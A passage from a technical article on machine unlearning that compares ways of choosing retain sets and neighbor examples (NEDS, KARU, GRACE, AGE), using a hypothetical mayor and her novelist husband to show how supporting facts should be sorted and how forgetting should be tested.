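Same-form questions protected their own group best, beating the other two retain sets by an average of 14.7 points, and protected the other groups reasonably well. When the retain loss instead kept all of the model's answer probabilities close to the original, same-form questions gave the best result in all three columns, though their lead on their own group was only 7.35 points. They were also the largest group, which may have helped a little.

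Even so, the protection was weak. The best-protected group still lost nearly half of its score, and trying to protect questions about the same profession hardly helped even those questions.

There is little evidence that protecting a mixture of neighboring concepts is safer than protecting one kind. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025) removed knowledge of 20 little-known people and compared three retain sets: facts directly linked to the targets, facts about people in the same profession, and an equal mix. Retaining same-profession facts preserved the most knowledge on separate test questions, while retaining directly linked facts allowed more forgetting with two of the three methods. The paper recommends diverse neighbors, but the equal mix wasn't better overall. The same-profession set was also about three times as large as the linked set, which may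 explain its advantage.

How often training repeats each set also matters. With 98 forget questions and 1,801 retain questions, pairing them one to one produced little forgetting in four passes. Cycling the forget questions through the whole retain set worked much better, but it also trains on each forget question about 18 times as often per pass. With one of the methods, one-to-one pairing caught up after 100 passes, so the ratio itself may not be the problem.

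### Picking individual neighbors

Knowing which kinds of neighbor are at risk doesn't tell a developer which examples to use. NEDS selects them from a knowledge graph. For each target, Dahal and colleagues collect facts connected to the target's subject and keep the ten most similar to it in meaning, which they call anchors. They then minimize

L = L(forget) + λ Σ wₙ · (−log pₙ)

where pₙ is the probability of the correct answer to anchor n and wₙ is its weight.

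On Mistral 7B, the score for retained facts was 0.839 with NEDS and 0.717 with NPO alone, at almost the same level of forgetting. This is the paper's main evidence that anchors help, but plain gradient ascent, which protects nothing, scored 0.834. All three scores were higher than the 0.653 from before unlearning, so something else, such as shorter answers, probably also raises the score. On Llama 3 8B, NPO alone scored 0.938, well above NEDS, but with much less forgetting.

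Dahal and colleagues also replaced up to 80 percent of the anchors with random, distant entities. The score for retained facts rose only from 0.882 to 0.894, which they take as a sign of robustness. But forgetting in this experiment was between 0.06 and 0.09, compared with 1.000 in the main results. The model had kept nearly all its knowledge of the targets, so the anchors had little damage to prevent.

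The evidence for Xu and colleagues' rule is better. Their method, KARU, keeps the whole retain set but draws nearby examples more often. It ranks retained examples by the distance between their activations and those of the forget set, and gives the example at rank r a sampling weight of

w = 1 + β · max(0, 1 − r/m)

where m is the number of examples that count as near and β sets how strongly to favor them. If m is 200 and β is 2, the nearest example has a weight of 2.99, the 100th has a weight of 2, and every example from the 200th onward has a weight of 1. Training therefore still covers distant knowledge.

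With everything else in KARU unchanged, this rule raised the neighbor score from 61.6 to 67.7 with one reinforcement learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. The remaining target knowledge changed by at most half a point, but the neighbor score was still far below the original 87.6. The distance measure could perhaps also be improved. Xu and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where the forget examples themselves vary widely. They chose it because it best separated forget examples from retained ones, which doesn't necessarily make it the best predictor of damage.

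Other researchers avoid favoring examples near the target. Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, compute the average gradient g_f of the unwanted outputs and subtract its direction from the gradient g of every candidate:

g⊥ = g − (g · g_f / ‖g_f‖²) g_f

They then group the candidates by what is left of each gradient after the subtraction and pick representative examples from each group. A candidate whose gradient lies mostly along g_f has little left, so its closeness to the target doesn't count. In most of their tests, this rule kept the model more useful than earlier rules that picked the examples least similar to the target, with comparable forgetting. Nobody has yet compared it with KARU's rule in the same experiment.

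### Replacing a springer with a spaniel

Image models allow another kind of protection, because most methods for erasing a concept make the model draw something else in its place, usually whatever an empty prompt or "a photo" would produce. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested whether the choice of replacement affects nearby concepts. They used 25 concepts in five groups. For one concept in each group, they tried a synonym, two close relatives, the general category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt as replacements.

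Replacing the removed concept with a synonym did the least damage but left the concept largely in place. Unrelated replacements did about as much damage as an empty prompt. Close relatives preserved the other concepts best in all five groups. For example, the model should draw a Clumber spaniel when asked for an English springer, or a moving van when asked for a garbage truck. These replacements probably require a smaller change to the weights because the model already draws the two concepts in similar ways.

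Their method, AGE, finds the replacement automatically. Let c be the erased concept, r a candidate replacement, f the original model's output and f′ the edited model's output. AGE looks for the r that maximizes

‖f′(c) − f(r)‖² + λ‖f′(r) − f(r)‖²

while training changes the weights to minimize the same expression. The first term is small for synonyms, so AGE avoids them. The second is large for concepts that the erasure has disturbed most, which tend to be close relatives. Training then pulls the output for r back toward the original, so AGE keeps shifting protection to whichever neighbor needs it most. The first term alone would favor distant concepts, so the result depends on λ. AGE can also blend several concepts into one replacement.

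After Bui and colleagues erased five of ten object classes, the model still drew the other five recognizably in 95.6 percent of pictures. The figure was 97.6 percent before erasure and 79.9 percent with the best earlier method. The two methods erased the target classes almost equally well, at 95.7 and 96.1 percent. But the ten classes are as different as churches, parachutes and garbage trucks, so the large gain mostly concerns distant concepts. The evidence about close neighbors comes from the smaller tests with the five groups.

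Those tests also showed that some concepts need protection even though they aren't near the target. The original model drew bell cotes and oboes correctly only about 60 percent of the time, and erasing almost any concept made it worse at drawing them. A developer who protects only the nearest concepts would miss these weakly learned ones.

Close replacements would suit people less well, since a neighboring mayor named in place of Corran could be falsely blamed for the ferry affair.

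### Orme's novels and Orme's marriage

All of these rules rank examples by how close they are to the target, but supporting facts are often close to it too. *GRACE* states that similar gradients can show that an example is relevant to a request, but not whether the model should forget or retain it.

Daniel Orme shows why a developer can't settle this for a whole entity at once. If the developer puts everything about Orme in the retain set, training protects the fact that he is married to Corran, and anyone who also learns that his wife is the mayor can identify her. If everything about him goes into the forget set, his readers lose his novels. The developer has to sort the facts one by one. Suppose the target is the fact that Corran is mayor, and a minimum cut has selected the marriage for removal:

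| Fact | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Orme is married to Corran | Remove | It links "Orme's wife" to Corran's name |
| Orme's wife is the mayor of Wexmouth | Keep | It no longer leads to Corran once the marriage is gone |
| Orme wrote three novels | Protect | It doesn't help anyone infer the target |
| Another novelist is married to an architect | Protect | It has the same relation as a removed fact |
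| Another town's mayor is a former teacher | Protect | It concerns the same office as the target |

If the cut had included the second fact instead, the first two decisions would be reversed. So the developer needs to choose which supporting facts to remove before building the retain set. NEDS doesn't include this step, and it would choose a fact like Corran's marriage as an anchor because that fact is both connected to her and similar in meaning.

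A fact that ends up in both sets can cancel its own removal. With gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set, the loss for such a fact is

log p − λ log p = (1 − λ) log p

If λ is 1, training has no effect on the fact, and if λ is greater than 1, the model learns the marriage better than before. Related facts can conflict more mildly, which may be why the concept of cats gradually returned as Amara and colleagues protected more animals that resemble cats.

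Dahal and colleagues have a filter that could prevent some of these conflicts, but they use it only to choose facts for their retention test. It excludes relations too close to the removed one, direct links between the two answers, and any path of up to three steps between them. It would probably exclude the marriage if it were applied to the anchors. It might also exclude harmless neighbors that need protection, so a developer would do better to check whether each path actually supports the target. Ling and colleagues' definition of a harmless answer is a suitable test for this. Such an answer must neither convey the removed knowledge nor help anyone infer or retrieve it.

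Some sentences contain both a fact to protect and a fact to remove, so they need to be split first. For example, the developer could split "Orme wrote his third novel in the house he shares with Corran" by putting "Orme wrote a third novel" in the retain set and leaving out the part about the house.

### Testing on protected questions

If the developer tests the model on the same neighbors that training protected, the result will probably look too good, because the model has practiced those answers and may have lost similar ones that nobody listed. Chang and Lee's comparison of retain sets has this weakness, since the paper describes no separation between training and test questions. The 53 percent for same-form questions may therefore partly reflect practice on those questions. Their results for groups outside the retain set are more informative.

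Dolgova and Stich give a formula for this gap, using their simple model of unlearning with random labels and a full retain set. A new example can be written as x = x_R + x_F, where x_R is a combination of retained examples and x_F a combination of deleted ones. Its score is then

score after unlearning = retrained score − (the part of the retrained score that comes from x_F)

If a retrained model would score a new example at 2.0 and x_F accounts for 0.8 of that, the unlearned model scores it at 1.2, but a test on the retained examples would show no error.

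A better test uses different people as well as different questions. If Corran's county has twelve other mayors, the developer could put six in the retain set and test on the other six, using the same relations and some new wording. Some test questions should mention Corran or Wexmouth in passing, because a model that can answer a question without such a mention can fail when one is added. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta partly did this by writing new questions about linked places and holding back some people from the same professions.

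The held-back mayors remain a fair test only while they stay out of training. If the developer finds that the model has forgotten one, adds that mayor to the retain set and runs the removal again, the next test needs different mayors. Otherwise it could miss new failures like those that followed each of Ko and colleagues' repairs.
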